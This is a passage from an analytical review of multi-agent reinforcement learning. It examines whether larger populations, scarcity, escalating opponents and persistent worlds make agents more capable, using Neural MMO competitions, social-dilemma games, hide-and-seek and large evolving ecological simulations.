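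One defence of the 2019 result is that agents from larger settings also won at low test caps, which should have been less familiar to them than to their opponents. The strength of this defence depends on whether the training caps were fixed or random, which is unsettled. Even at a low test cap, agents from the one-policy group faced unfamiliar opponents, because they had only ever met copies of themselves.

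A better control would build on the tournament missing from the Neural MMO experiments. It would use one policy trained at a fixed cap of 16 agents and another trained at a fixed cap of 128, with equal experience and map size. The experimenter would then place a few agents of each policy in worlds of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents, and fill the remaining places with opponents that neither policy had met. If the policy trained at 128 lived longer even in the world of 16, unfamiliar density could not explain its advantage. If each policy did best near its own training cap, familiarity with that density would be the more likely explanation.

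One could also train the policy from the 16-agent population briefly at 128. If it caught up with the policy trained at 128 in a small fraction of its original training time, then training with the larger population added little that was hard to learn.

Chen and colleagues released 20 policies from a 2022 competition, some scripted and some learned, to serve as opponents in this kind of robustness test.

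### The Neural MMO competitions

Public competitions have tested Neural MMO policies against unfamiliar opponents more thoroughly than the scale experiments did. Suarez recounts that the first, in 2021, drew more than 200 sign-ups but only a handful of capable entries. The next three, in 2022 and 2023, all used worlds of 128 agents. None of them compared policies trained at different population caps, so they offer good examples of testing but no direct evidence about scale.

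The first competition of 2022, held at the IJCAI conference, received 1,679 submissions. Each policy controlled a team of eight agents against 15 other teams on randomly generated maps. Teams scored points for exploring, foraging, collecting equipment and defeating opponents. Participants first faced built-in teams in three stages: scripted bots, then agents trained to act individually, then agents trained to act as a team. They also faced one another in matches between 16 randomly chosen submissions. In the final evaluation, each policy played about 1,000 matches, and the organisers ranked the policies with TrueSkill.

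Forty-eight teams got past the scripted bots. Twenty won at least some matches against the individually trained agents, and seven won some against the trained teams. Chen and colleagues report that some policies ranked high against the built-in opponents but lost that advantage against other participants, which they interpret as overfitting. But the top scores in the hardest built-in stage were similar to those in the final matches between participants, so strong reference opponents may be a fair substitute for a field of rivals that takes fewer resources. Chen and colleagues classify two of the top five entries as rule-based, two as learned and one as a hybrid, so training was not the only way to produce a robust policy.

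The second competition of 2022, at NeurIPS, used a more complex game and scored teams on kills and on how long they survived compared with the others. Twenty-two participants won all ten of their matches against scripted teams, but only three did so against trained ones. Among 16 equal teams, each would win a given match about 6% of the time, so ten wins in a row are very unlikely to be luck. Only the matches against trained teams showed differences in skill among the 22.

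Most participants' rankings shifted as their opponents changed. Liu and colleagues single out one policy that did well against the scripted teams but poorly against the trained teams and the other participants.

The winner, Realikun, came first in every part of the competition. Liu and colleagues think it benefited from its rivals' caution. Surviving longest was worth 10 points and each kill only half a point, so most teams avoided fights and were at a disadvantage when they had to fight. An aggressive policy did well against these teams, as Rock does against many Scissors. But Realikun also beat built-in teams that the organisers had trained to fight, so its success did not depend entirely on timid opponents.

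The 2023 competition, whose results appeared in 2025, gave each agent a task, such as reaching a place or acquiring an item, and scored policies by the share of tasks they completed. Only about 2% of the tasks overlapped exactly with those in the training set that the organisers supplied. In a preliminary test, each policy controlled all 128 agents. In the final, nine policies controlled 14 agents each in the same world, and two untrained agents took the remaining places. The final ran for 1,800 episodes on 256 maps that the organisers had held back. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* gives these completion rates:

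| Policy | Among its own copies | Among rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.1% | 25.2% |
| Yao Feng | 16.6% | 24.9% |
| Saidinesh | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| Mori | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Organisers' baseline | 6.0% | 6.4% |

Takeru's score rose by almost half when rivals replaced most of its copies. The organisers attribute this to strong opponents getting in the way of completing tasks, since the best policy has no opponents stronger than its own copies. The preliminary test used only four maps, so the change of maps may explain part of the rise.

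The policies ranked in the same order in both tests, so self-contained evaluation can rank policies correctly. However, it understated the differences between them. Takeru completed 2.9 times as many tasks as the baseline when tested among its own copies, and 3.9 times as many when tested among rivals.

Before awarding prizes, the organisers retrained the top five entries from their source code for eight hours each. Four finished in their original ranks, but the fifth, Mori, did not quite reproduce its result, which the organisers attributed to the random seed. Mori's developer, Kun Zhang, had suggested searching for lucky seeds as a practical way to raise scores, while acknowledging that this does not make the method better. An experiment on population size has the same problem if it trains only one policy at each cap, because the effect of a lucky seed could be mistaken for an effect of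 scale.

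## How crowding can teach: scarcity, density and escalating opponents

Other agents can put pressure on a learner by using up resources it needs, such as food or space, or by getting better at beating it. The first kind of pressure, scarcity, depends on the number of agents relative to the resources available, and it would arise even if the rivals never learned. The second, escalation, requires rivals that learn, but it can happen with only two agents. Arguments for larger populations usually rely on both, but on a fixed map only scarcity is sure to grow with the number of agents.

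### How many agents a forest can feed

The 2019 rules of Neural MMO are simple enough to work out the food supply. An agent starts with 32 units of food and burns one per tick. Stepping onto a forest tile gives it 5 units and strips the tile, which then takes 40 ticks on average to grow back. Even if an agent eats each tile the moment it returns, a tile supplies only 5/40 of a unit per tick. If agents can reach F forest tiles, the number they can feed is therefore at most

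F × 0.025 × 5 = F / 8

Random maps differ, but suppose for illustration that 200 forest tiles lie within easy reach of the edge, where agents enter. At eight tiles per agent, they can feed 25 agents. A world capped at 16 agents needs only 128 of these tiles, so no agent has to leave the area. A full world of 128 agents needs 1,024 forest tiles, about a sixth of all the tiles on an 80 × 80 map. At least 103 of those agents must go inland, take food from others or starve.

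A smaller case shows how this could change what agents learn. A lone agent can live by walking round a ring of ten forest tiles beside water. It passes each tile every ten ticks and finds food there 22% of the time, so it gets 1.1 units per tick. If a second agent joins on the opposite side of the ring, an agent passes each tile every five ticks and finds food only 12% of the time. Each agent then gets about 0.6 units per tick, and both run out of food after about 80 ticks.

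The lone agent has little reason to explore, because it can also survive by circling. Once a rival joins the ring, circling is no longer enough to survive. *Neural MMO* makes the same point more generally, stating that "survival is trivial with a single agent" but requires intelligent exploration once others compete for the food.

The food supply limits how many agents can live indefinitely, but more can be alive at once because each arrives with 32 units of food. When that runs out, an agent can last 10 more ticks, losing one of its 10 health points to hunger each tick. If agents never left the 200 tiles near the edge, each would live for at most about 67 ticks: 32 on its starting food, 25 on its share of the forest and 10 on its health. Since one agent enters per tick, the world would hold about 67 agents, and raising the cap from 67 to 128 would change nothing. A higher cap adds pressure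 only once agents forage well enough to fill the world.

Scarcity makes killing worthwhile as well as exploration, because agents can take food and water from each other. In the 2019 rules, each point of damage moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A melee blow does 10 points of damage, which kills a healthy agent and gives the attacker as much food as two forest tiles. Fighting adds no food to the world, but each death leaves one fewer agent to feed.

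### Changing scarcity or density alone

Scarcity can change what agents learn even when their number stays the same. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two agents in a game called Gathering, where agents collect apples that reappear after a set delay. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from the game after two hits. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

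The researchers varied how fast apples returned and how long a tagged rival stayed away. After 40 million steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a tag removed the rival for long, and less often where apples were plentiful or a tag removed the rival only briefly. Scarcity thus taught the agents mainly to be aggressive.

Studying density requires adding agents to an unchanged map. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this while preparing agents for a study of cooperation. In their game, Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches and regrow faster when more are left. If agents strip a patch completely, it never recovers. The researchers started with one agent and added more until there were seven, each with its own network.

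The total harvest was highest with one agent. It stayed good with two to four agents in all five random seeds, then collapsed with five to seven, as agents stripped the patches early in each episode. Willis and colleagues explain that the agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while all the agents share the loss from slower regrowth. Each extra agent makes that share smaller, until an agent gains more from overharvesting than it loses.

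Clean Up, a second game in the same study, provides a rough control. The researchers scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of agents, and total reward rose steadily from one agent to seven. Adding agents was harmful in Commons Harvest, where each had less to live on, but not in Clean Up. The comparison is imperfect because agents in Clean Up must also clean a river, and they began with a policy that could already do this.

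The larger groups in Commons Harvest also had more training, which could have contributed to the collapse, because Willis and colleagues kept training the same agents as they added new ones. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, found that agents can ruin a shared food supply by becoming better at collecting it. In their game, an empty apple site has a 10% chance per step of refilling if more than four apples remain nearby, 1% if one or two remain, and no chance if none do.

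One agent on a small map learned to harvest apples sustainably. Twelve agents on a larger map did well for about 900 episodes while they learned to move towards apples. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover, because the agents had learned to tag one another with a beam that removes its target for 25 steps. With fewer agents foraging at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. With the beam disabled, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

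In effect, the agents had learned to reduce the crowding. Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one of the twelve could fire the beam. That agent kept its rivals out of a small territory and harvested carefully enough to keep apples growing there, while the others stripped most of the rest of the map.

In these experiments, crowding changed how hard agents competed more clearly than it improved their foraging. *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a similar change in a game called Survivor. With 225 agents, most gathered food and left one another alone. With 630, those near the food rushed to it, and those farther away formed groups and attacked other agents. The reward encouraged this, since a group attack earned a point while a lone attack lost a tenth of a point.

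*Involution game with migration and spatial heterogeneity of social resources* (2026) varies density more cleanly, in a simple model without neural networks. The lattice stays at 100 × 100 cells while the number of agents goes from 2,000 to 8,000, and each agent follows either a low-effort or a high-effort strategy. Higher density pushed the agents towards all choosing high effort, even when resources were evenly spread. But the agents only choose between these two given strategies, so they can work harder without learning anything new.

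### Opponents that improve

Two players are enough for escalation. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one player placing black stones on a Go board to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and then there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places white stones in turn, the puzzle becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

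Leibo and colleagues use the word "challenge" for any change in how good one policy is relative to others. When an opponent learns to counter a player's strategy, that strategy earns less and some alternatives become better. The player then changes its behaviour by following its rewards, without trying random actions to explore. They call this exploration by exploitation. A series of such challenges makes up an autocurriculum.

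The challenges don't necessarily get harder. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same strategies forever, relearning ones they had forgotten. Leibo and colleagues note that successful self-play programs usually train against many older policies as well as the latest one, which keeps earlier strategies from working again.

The best-known demonstration came from OpenAI later in 2019. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40% of it. After that, hiders get +1 per step if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and seekers get the opposite. Agents earn nothing for touching objects, yet they learned to use them:

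| Episodes so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to make shelters |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far from their shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter |
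| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each new behaviour gave the other side a new problem. No game had more than six agents, so the number of concurrent agents cannot explain the progression. The agents shared one set of weights, but runs with a separate network for each agent also reached all six stages, although they needed more experience.

When Baker and colleagues say that scale played a critical role, they mean the amount of data in each update. Their default batch held 64,000 short segments of play. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never reached the stage at which hiders lock up the ramps. The standard run took 31.7 billion frames to reach that stage.

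Baker and colleagues also tested whether the skills learned through this escalation carried over to other tasks. On three of five new tasks, such as locking boxes in a hidden order, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster and scored higher than agents starting from scratch or agents trained to seek out novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at counting hidden boxes, and they learned to build a shelter round a fixed object slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although hiders do something similar in the game. The team concluded that the skills were hard to reuse outside hide-and-seek.

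Later researchers saw similar progressions in more crowded worlds. Suarez and colleagues rewarded Neural MMO agents only for staying alive, and the agents learned first to forage, then to fight, and finally to hunt weak computer-controlled characters for experience and armour. The researchers credit this to a multiagent autocurriculum. The progression was similar with population caps of 256 and 1,024, but the result doesn't show whether 16 agents would have followed the same path.

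*Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem* (2020) tests more directly whether agents need to keep learning. The experimenters mixed prey that acted at random, trained prey with frozen networks, and trained prey that continued to learn. The random prey soon died out, followed by the frozen prey, and the prey that kept learning took over. All three kinds lived in the same world, so a difference in crowding cannot explain the result. However, the experiment does not separate the effects of improving predators and improving rivals, and changes in the numbers of each may also have mattered.

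### Groups that grow when they succeed

Malthusian reinforcement learning uses crowding to drive learning. Leibo and colleagues divide the agents into species, each with its own network, and spread them over many copies of a game, which they call islands. A species has a weight wᵢ for each island i, and the share of its members that it sends there is

μᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

After each episode, the algorithm updates the weights:

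w ← w + α Σᵢ ∇μᵢ · (φᵢ − η log μᵢ)

Here φᵢ is the average return of the species' members on island i, and α sets how fast the number of members on each island responds to these returns. The term with η keeps some members on the poorer islands. For example, suppose a species of 960 agents is split equally between two islands, with average returns of 100 on one and 60 on the other. With α = 0.0001, the value in one of the experiments, the next split is 50.05% to 49.95%, a shift of about half an agent. Over many episodes, the better island fills up, and crowding may then erase its advantage.

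The total number of agents stays the same, which keeps the amount of computation fixed, so one island can grow only if others shrink. This process, which Leibo and colleagues compare to migration, exposes agents to a range of crowd sizes in one training run, without the experimenter having to choose a size.

They tested it in Clamity, a game in which each agent is a young clam that swims until it settles permanently. A settled clam grows a shell and collects food in proportion to its size, but shells that touch collect nothing. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than 10 steps from the start. A clam that settles immediately also starts collecting food immediately, and settling one step later always slightly reduces its total unless it goes all the way to a patch. The learning rule therefore pushes a lone agent towards settling on the first step rather than swimming to a patch.

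When many clams start together, they block one another, so they earn more by spreading out, and some come across the patches. The researchers then tested members of each species alone on an island. The agents trained with changing group sizes swam straight to a patch and settled there. Agents trained alone never escaped the trap, and agents given an added reward for meeting things they failed to predict found patches only occasionally, early in training.

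This is stronger evidence that crowding teaches than the merged tournaments in Neural MMO. The agents were tested without rivals, so they could not have done better merely because they were used to a crowd. The researchers also compared the methods at equal numbers of network updates. However, they designed Clamity so that avoiding neighbours leads towards the best solution. Clams also cannot attack one another, which would be the easiest alternative to exploring.

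Crowding itself mattered more than changes in group size. In most runs, the best islands settled at about 32 agents, so Leibo and colleagues also trained groups fixed at 32. Those agents found the patches too, though apparently less reliably, and their performance later fell back to that of agents caught in the trap. Changing group sizes may therefore help agents find a good solution and keep it. It also saves experimenters from searching for the right size, since the fixed size of 32 came from the runs in which sizes changed.

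A second game, Allelopathy, rewards specialisation. Two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth, so an agent that eats only one kind helps those that eat the other. An agent also earns more per shrub the longer it sticks to one kind. With 960 agents on 60 islands, four species of 240 agents earned more than one species of 960, both per agent and in total. Island group sizes were the same in both versions, so they could not explain the difference. Each species had its own network, so it could specialise without having to learn both diets and choose between them.

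Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that populations, like strategies, can oscillate without improving. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that the search driven by population pressure is bounded because it depends on competition, and that agents often fail to reach cooperative solutions this way. Allelopathy is only a partial exception, because its specialists help one another by doing what already earns them the most reward.

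### When pressure teaches little

Agents may die before they learn. Under the 2019 rules, a Neural MMO agent that finds neither food nor water dies after about 37 ticks, and once its 15 ticks of protection end, a single melee attack can kill it sooner. An agent that dies at tick 20 provides no evidence about whether forest 40 tiles inland is worth the trip. Sharing weights reduces the problem, because all the other agents learn from one that gets there. With separate networks, the agents that survive longest also get the most practice. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) identifies this as a risk in its own environment, though no such gap between agents appeared over 100 million steps of training.

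More competition can also disrupt skills that agents would otherwise learn. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) describes a game in which two agents must stay in a safe zone and collect healing items. In the most competitive of its four variants, agents learned the same basic strategy as in the others but often wandered out of the zone or ignored visible items. This finding comes from watching the agents play after 10 million steps, and longer training might have removed the difference.

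One remedy is to add agents gradually. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a few agents until they stop improving, clones each one and trains the doubled group, repeating this until the group reaches the target size. Agents therefore learn the basics before they face a large crowd. If this works better than starting with the full number, the order in which agents face crowds of different sizes matters as well as the final size.

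Agents that fight may also have less time to learn anything else. On small maps in the 2021 version of Neural MMO, agents that could not fight lived for 132 ticks on average and travelled 9.7 tiles, while agents that could fight lived for 52 ticks and travelled 5.1 tiles. The fighting agents travelled less partly because they died sooner. Whether this is a loss of skill depends on the test. In the 2019 tournaments, agents that had learned only to forage lost to agents that had also learned to fight.

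Better learning can make a crowd worse off as a whole. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that shared a limited resource, varying whether it was scarce. Reinforcement learning and a mixture of different models made the agents overload the resource more often when it was scarce, but brought overloads close to zero when it was plentiful.

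The 2019 Neural MMO paper warns that competition only magnifies a curriculum, and explains this by comparing worlds to climates. Jungles produce more variety of life than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountains. In a world whose only resource is a ring of forest tiles, extra agents could learn to leave the ring or fight over it, but little else.

Hide-and-seek had the same kind of limit even with plenty of objects to use. When Baker and colleagues randomised the environment less, fewer of the six stages appeared, and hiders sometimes ended up just running away with a box as a shield. The researchers expected no further stages without changes to the game, because the set of useful strategies was limited.

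## Larger worlds that are never reset

Agents in a persistent world must live with what earlier agents did, whereas each game of hide-and-seek began with a fresh set of boxes and ramps. Researchers have run persistent worlds with more than 60,000 agents at once, compared with 128 in the 2019 Neural MMO tournament, and a useful behaviour appeared more reliably as the worlds grew. It is hard to tell whether larger worlds produce better agents or only give useful behaviours more chances to appear.

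### What persistence adds

An inherited landscape can shape how agents evolve. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017) gives the example of beavers, whose dams can alter conditions for many species over many generations. Later animals inherit this altered landscape as well as their genes, and it affects which traits help them survive. In a simulated world, agents might inherit food left by those that died.

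Different policies can also coexist for a long time. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated a world of thousands of agents for a million steps without a reset. Two foraging strategies emerged and persisted. Some agents travelled in straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and let it spread.

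Extinction is also final in a fully persistent world, because no policy survives to improve further. But if every agent in an episodic run dies, the next episode starts with new agents that use the trained network. Neural MMO kept adding agents, so its worlds could never empty for good. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that starts again with random networks if every agent dies, although this did not happen in its scaling runs.

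No published experiment appears to have compared training with and without resets in a world of many agents, with everything else equal. Hamon and colleagues argue that some of what they saw, such as linked booms and crashes in food and population, could not occur with resets. That is plausible, since a reset would restore the food, but their main text doesn't describe a matching run with resets.

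The closest comparisons involve a single agent, and they show no advantage for persistence. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares agents trained over one very long life with agents trained in episodes, using the same test tasks for both. On a salad-making task in an unchanging world, the episodic agent solved 12% of the test tasks and the agent trained without resets solved none. Without resets, agents often got stuck in corners or areas with no resources. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), simulated robots that could choose when to reset often did about as well as robots with fixed reset rules, but a humanoid robot did considerably worse.

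These results show that a lone learner can benefit from being rescued when it gets stuck, but they don't measure the effect of living in a landscape that other agents have already changed. Testing that would require running two copies of one world with the same number of agents and steps, and restoring the landscape in only one.

### Sixty thousand agents and no reward

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) tests the widest range of sizes for a persistent world, from 64 × 64 to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Each world starts with one agent per 32 cells, so the smallest has 128 agents and the largest 32,768. After that, the population changes through births and deaths.

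The agents receive no reward and do not learn during their lives. Each has its own small neural network, with about 22,000 weights in the main experiments. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a child, whose network is a copy of its parent's with a little random noise added. Policies that lead to more surviving children become more common. Because each agent has its own network, larger populations contain more distinct policies, although close relatives have similar ones.

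Agents need water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up their bodies. Every action uses some water and energy, and a parent must give each child a fixed amount of biomass. The total amount of biomass never changes, and a dead agent's biomass stays on the cell where it died. Energy grows slowly on biomass that no agent is carrying. Agents also take increasing damage as they age, so none lives forever.

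The main test takes place on a beach that is part water and part dry land. Agents can collect biomass on land, but they die if they can't get back to water. Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that sense only their own bodies and the cell they occupy with agents that also have a compass.

One run on a map of 256 × 256 cells, in which agents had no compass, shows how a population can cause its own extinction. The agents in the water multiplied at first. Some then stumbled onto land, could not find their way back and died there. By step 50,000, their bodies had nearly doubled the loose biomass on land, and the water no longer held enough biomass to support many agents. The last agent died at around step 185,000.

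In a matching run with a compass, the water also lost biomass at first. Around step 150,000, some agents began walking inland to collect biomass and returning to the water, a behaviour the researchers call mining. They had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population lasted for the full 2 million steps. The deposits they lived on came from earlier agents that lacked this skill, which is an example of ecological inheritance. A world that reset every few thousand steps would have removed the deposits before any agent could use them.

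### What changed with the size of the world

Bejjani and colleagues ran each size four times with a compass and four times without. They counted a run as mining if the loose biomass on land fell at least 10% from its highest point:

| World (cells) | Starting agents | Mining, with compass | Died out, with compass | Average fall in land biomass when mining | Average survival without compass (steps) |
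|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 82% | 38,000 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 58% | 66,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 45% | 146,000 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 20% | 845,000 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 14% | Over 2 million |

Populations without a compass mined in only one of 20 runs, at the largest size. Those in the four smaller sizes all died out.

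Four runs per size are few, so the researchers added 192 runs at two sizes, 128 × 128 and 512 × 512. They fitted a statistical model to estimate hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event happens in two groups, counting only the runs where it has not happened yet. For mining, the ratio was 6.07 in favour of the larger world, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.61 to 10.20. For extinction it was 0.04, so populations in the smaller world died out about 25 times as fast.

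The compass sensor had hazard ratios of 34.59 for mining and 0.03 for extinction, an even stronger effect than that of a 16-fold larger world.

In the original runs that did mine, mining began after about 58,000 steps on average at both 128 × 128 and 512 × 512, so the sixfold rate doesn't mean that a typical large world discovered mining in a sixth of the time. The hazard ratio is probably that high in large part because some small worlds never mined. Bejjani and colleagues also write in one place that mining comes sooner in smaller worlds, which contradicts their fitted model.

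The shape of the land also affected the results. At 512 × 512, populations with a compass mined in 13 of 16 runs across four other terrains, compared with 6 of 16 for those without one. All eight compass runs on an island or an isthmus led to mining, but in three of the eight on terrain with a lake or a channel, the population died out. The researchers suspect that the island and the isthmus are easier because walking straight east or west always leads back to water.

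The count of mining runs also depends on the 10% threshold. In the largest world, the falls ranged from 11.1% to 16.2%, just above it. With a 20% threshold, the number of successful runs would have been two, three, four, one and none, from the smallest world to the largest. These percentages describe only the first mining event in each run, and 14% of a huge beach is far more biomass than 58% of a small one, though the large world also has far more agents to share it. As worlds grew, runs became steadily more likely to include some mining, but agents cleared a smaller share of the beach.

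### Carrying capacity sets the numbers

A larger world has more concurrent agents, more births, more distinct policies and more room. To separate the effect of the number of agents from that of area, Bejjani and colleagues kept the map at 256 × 256 cells and varied the starting number of agents from 128 to 8,192.

The starting number made no clear difference for agents with a compass. They mined in 27 of 28 runs, and three of the populations died out. The populations converged on similar sizes within the first 50,000 steps. Small populations grew and large ones shrank until they reached the world's carrying capacity, the number of agents its resources could keep alive. Populations that began with 128 agents peaked at 3,178 on average, and those that began with 8,192 later peaked at 4,026. The second figure is higher partly because each starting agent adds biomass that stays in the world after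 it dies.

The experiment shows that setting the starting number of agents is a poor way to control a population that can breed. The starting number hardly affected the population after the opening phase, so the result is not evidence that population size is unimportant. A cap works better in worlds like Neural MMO, where the program supplies the agents, but even there the food limits how many can live for long.

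Changing the resources did make a difference. The researchers varied the share of cells that hold biomass at the start, and richer worlds had larger populations, more consistent mining and fewer extinctions:

| Cells with biomass at the start | Average peak population | Biomass cells per agent at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 1,608 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 8 | 2,466 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 4 | 3,786 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 2 | 5,353 | 6.1 |

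Bejjani and colleagues think larger populations were more likely to produce the mutations needed for mining. That may be right, but the richer worlds were also less crowded relative to their resources, as the last column shows. If scarcity had driven learning, agents in the poorest worlds should have learned the most. Richer worlds may also have helped in simpler ways, for instance by leaving more biomass on land to reward agents that reached it.

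One reason for caution in applying the results to reinforcement learning is that extra agents can help in a different way there. In evolution, every birth tries out a new set of weights, so a larger population searches more possibilities at once. In reinforcement learning with shared weights, extra agents supply more experience to one network. Both effects can speed up improvement, and neither depends on competitive pressure.

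*Different evolutionary paths to complexity for small and large populations* (2016) set the number of individuals directly in Avida, a system where the organisms are evolving computer programs. It ran each population size 100 times for 250,000 generations. Forty-seven of the populations with 10 individuals died out, but only one of those with 20 did, and none with 30 or more. The small populations had evolved long genomes that accumulated harmful mutations until no offspring could survive.

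In that system, low numbers were no longer a danger once the population reached 30. Bejjani and colleagues' smallest worlds began with 128 agents and still usually died out, perhaps because agents shifted the biomass onto land where they could not use it. The two systems differ too much to treat 30 as a general threshold.

### Is a large world many small ones?

A large world could appear more reliable because it contains many regions whose fluctuations cancel out. Bejjani and colleagues call this self-averaging. To try to rule it out, they ran four worlds of 512 × 512 cells, 16 worlds of 256 × 256 and 64 worlds of 128 × 128, so that each group had the same total area and total number of starting agents.

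The researchers expected mining and extinction to be about equally common in all three groups if a large world behaved like many small ones. But with a compass, the populations in all four of the largest worlds mined and none died out. Populations mined in 15 of the 16 middle-sized worlds. At 128 × 128, mining was unreliable and many populations died out. The researchers concluded that self-averaging could not explain the results and that scale changes the dynamics.

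But equal rates are the wrong prediction. A large world made of independent patches needs only some of them to mine, and it dies out only if every patch does. If each patch mines with probability p and dies out with probability e, then for n patches

P(at least one patch mines) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(every patch dies out) = eⁿ

The first set of runs gives p = 75% and e = 25% at 128 × 128, but from only four runs. The set of 192 runs gives a rougher but better-supported estimate. Mining occurred in 68 of those runs and extinction in 135. If the populations in all 32 larger worlds with a compass mined and survived, then at most 36 of the 64 populations in smaller worlds with a compass mined (56%), and at least 39 died out (61%).

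The 10% threshold makes mining harder to detect in a large world. When a 128 × 128 world mined, its land biomass fell by 58% on average. If one patch out of four does this while the others stay unchanged, the total falls by about 15%, which counts as mining. If one patch out of 16 does it, the total falls by less than 4%, which doesn't count. It takes three such patches to pass the threshold. Using both sets of rates, the independent-patch model predicts:

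| World | Patches | Patches that must mine | Predicted mining | Observed mining | Predicted extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 1 | 96% to 99.6% | 15 of 16 (94%) | 0.4% to 14% |
| 512 × 512 | 16 | 3 | Over 99.9% | 4 of 4 | Under 0.1% |

The mining results are almost exactly what independent patches would produce. Even if only 40% of small worlds mined, a 512 × 512 world would pass the threshold about 98% of the time. The timing of mining could lower that figure, because some patches may still be gaining biomass while others lose it. The sixfold hazard ratio isn't evidence of cooperation between patches either, because 16 independent patches would start mining 16 times as often as one, before allowing for the threshold.

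The patches are idealised, since cutting up a large beach would leave some squares with no water and others with no land. If the beach keeps its shape as it grows, a 512 × 512 world has four times the shoreline of a 128 × 128 world, so four patches may be a fairer comparison than 16. With four patches, the model predicts mining in at least 96% of the larger worlds, which still fits the four successes out of four.

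The control therefore can't show that connected land makes any one region more likely to discover mining. It does show that one large world is a better choice than one small world for an experimenter who wants a surviving population of miners. Large worlds also take less computing time for the same total area. At the speeds Bejjani and colleagues report, four full runs at 512 × 512 would take about 12 hours on one graphics processor, while 64 full runs at 128 × 128 would take about 64 hours, or less if some of the small populations died early.

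The researchers could create a fairer control without new simulations by sorting the 64 small worlds into four groups of 16, adding up the land biomass in each group and applying the 10% rule to the totals. Any remaining difference from the four large worlds would have to come from the connections between regions or from the shape of the beach. The researchers could also build walls inside a large world and compare it with an open one.

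Other results from the same paper are harder to explain with independent patches, because populations in larger worlds evidently survived longer than a set of separate small ones would. Without a compass, the four populations at 128 × 128 died out after 55,000 to 90,000 steps. A larger world made of such patches would last only as long as its longest-lived patch, but the four populations at 512 × 512 lasted for 280,000 to 1,085,000 steps, and those in the largest world were still alive at 2 million.

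One possible reason is that a larger beach has less shoreline relative to its water. Doubling the beach's length and width quadruples the area of water but only doubles the shoreline, so a smaller fraction of the agents are close enough to wander onto land and die there. Biomass would then leave the water more slowly, and the population would have more time to discover how to get back. This would be an effect of world size, but not of competition. Extra time alone was not enough for agents to learn the skill, since none of the populations without a compass at 512 × 512 ever mined the beach.

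The researchers also varied the size of the agents' networks. On maps of 256 × 256 cells, every population with the smallest network died out, while those on 512 × 512 maps mined consistently. If that means all four runs failed in the small world and all four succeeded in the large one, and if a large world behaves like four independent small ones, the probability of seeing both results is at most about 8%, whatever the chance of success in a single small world. This is some evidence that connected land helps, but the contrast is one of the sharpest among several network sizes and rests on eight runs.

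Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a locally successful mutation takes longer to spread across a large world, which gives other kinds of policy time to develop. Migration could also help, because survivors from one region can repopulate another after a local collapse, which cannot happen between separate small worlds. They did not test either explanation separately.

### Did the agents become more skilful?

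The beach experiments measure how often a behaviour appears. They don't put populations from different worlds together to compare their skill, for example by testing whether miners from the largest world collect more biomass than miners from the smallest. The paper does report some measures of how effectively agents behaved in another set of worlds, called Ocean, where agents could also attack.

An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, which can then eat what they were carrying. Some agents could see a 7 × 7 patch of cells around them, while others were blind but had a compass. The table gives two averages for each group, the share of the world's biomass inside living agents and the number of kills per attack:

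| World (cells) | Biomass in agents, sighted | Biomass in agents, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 41% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
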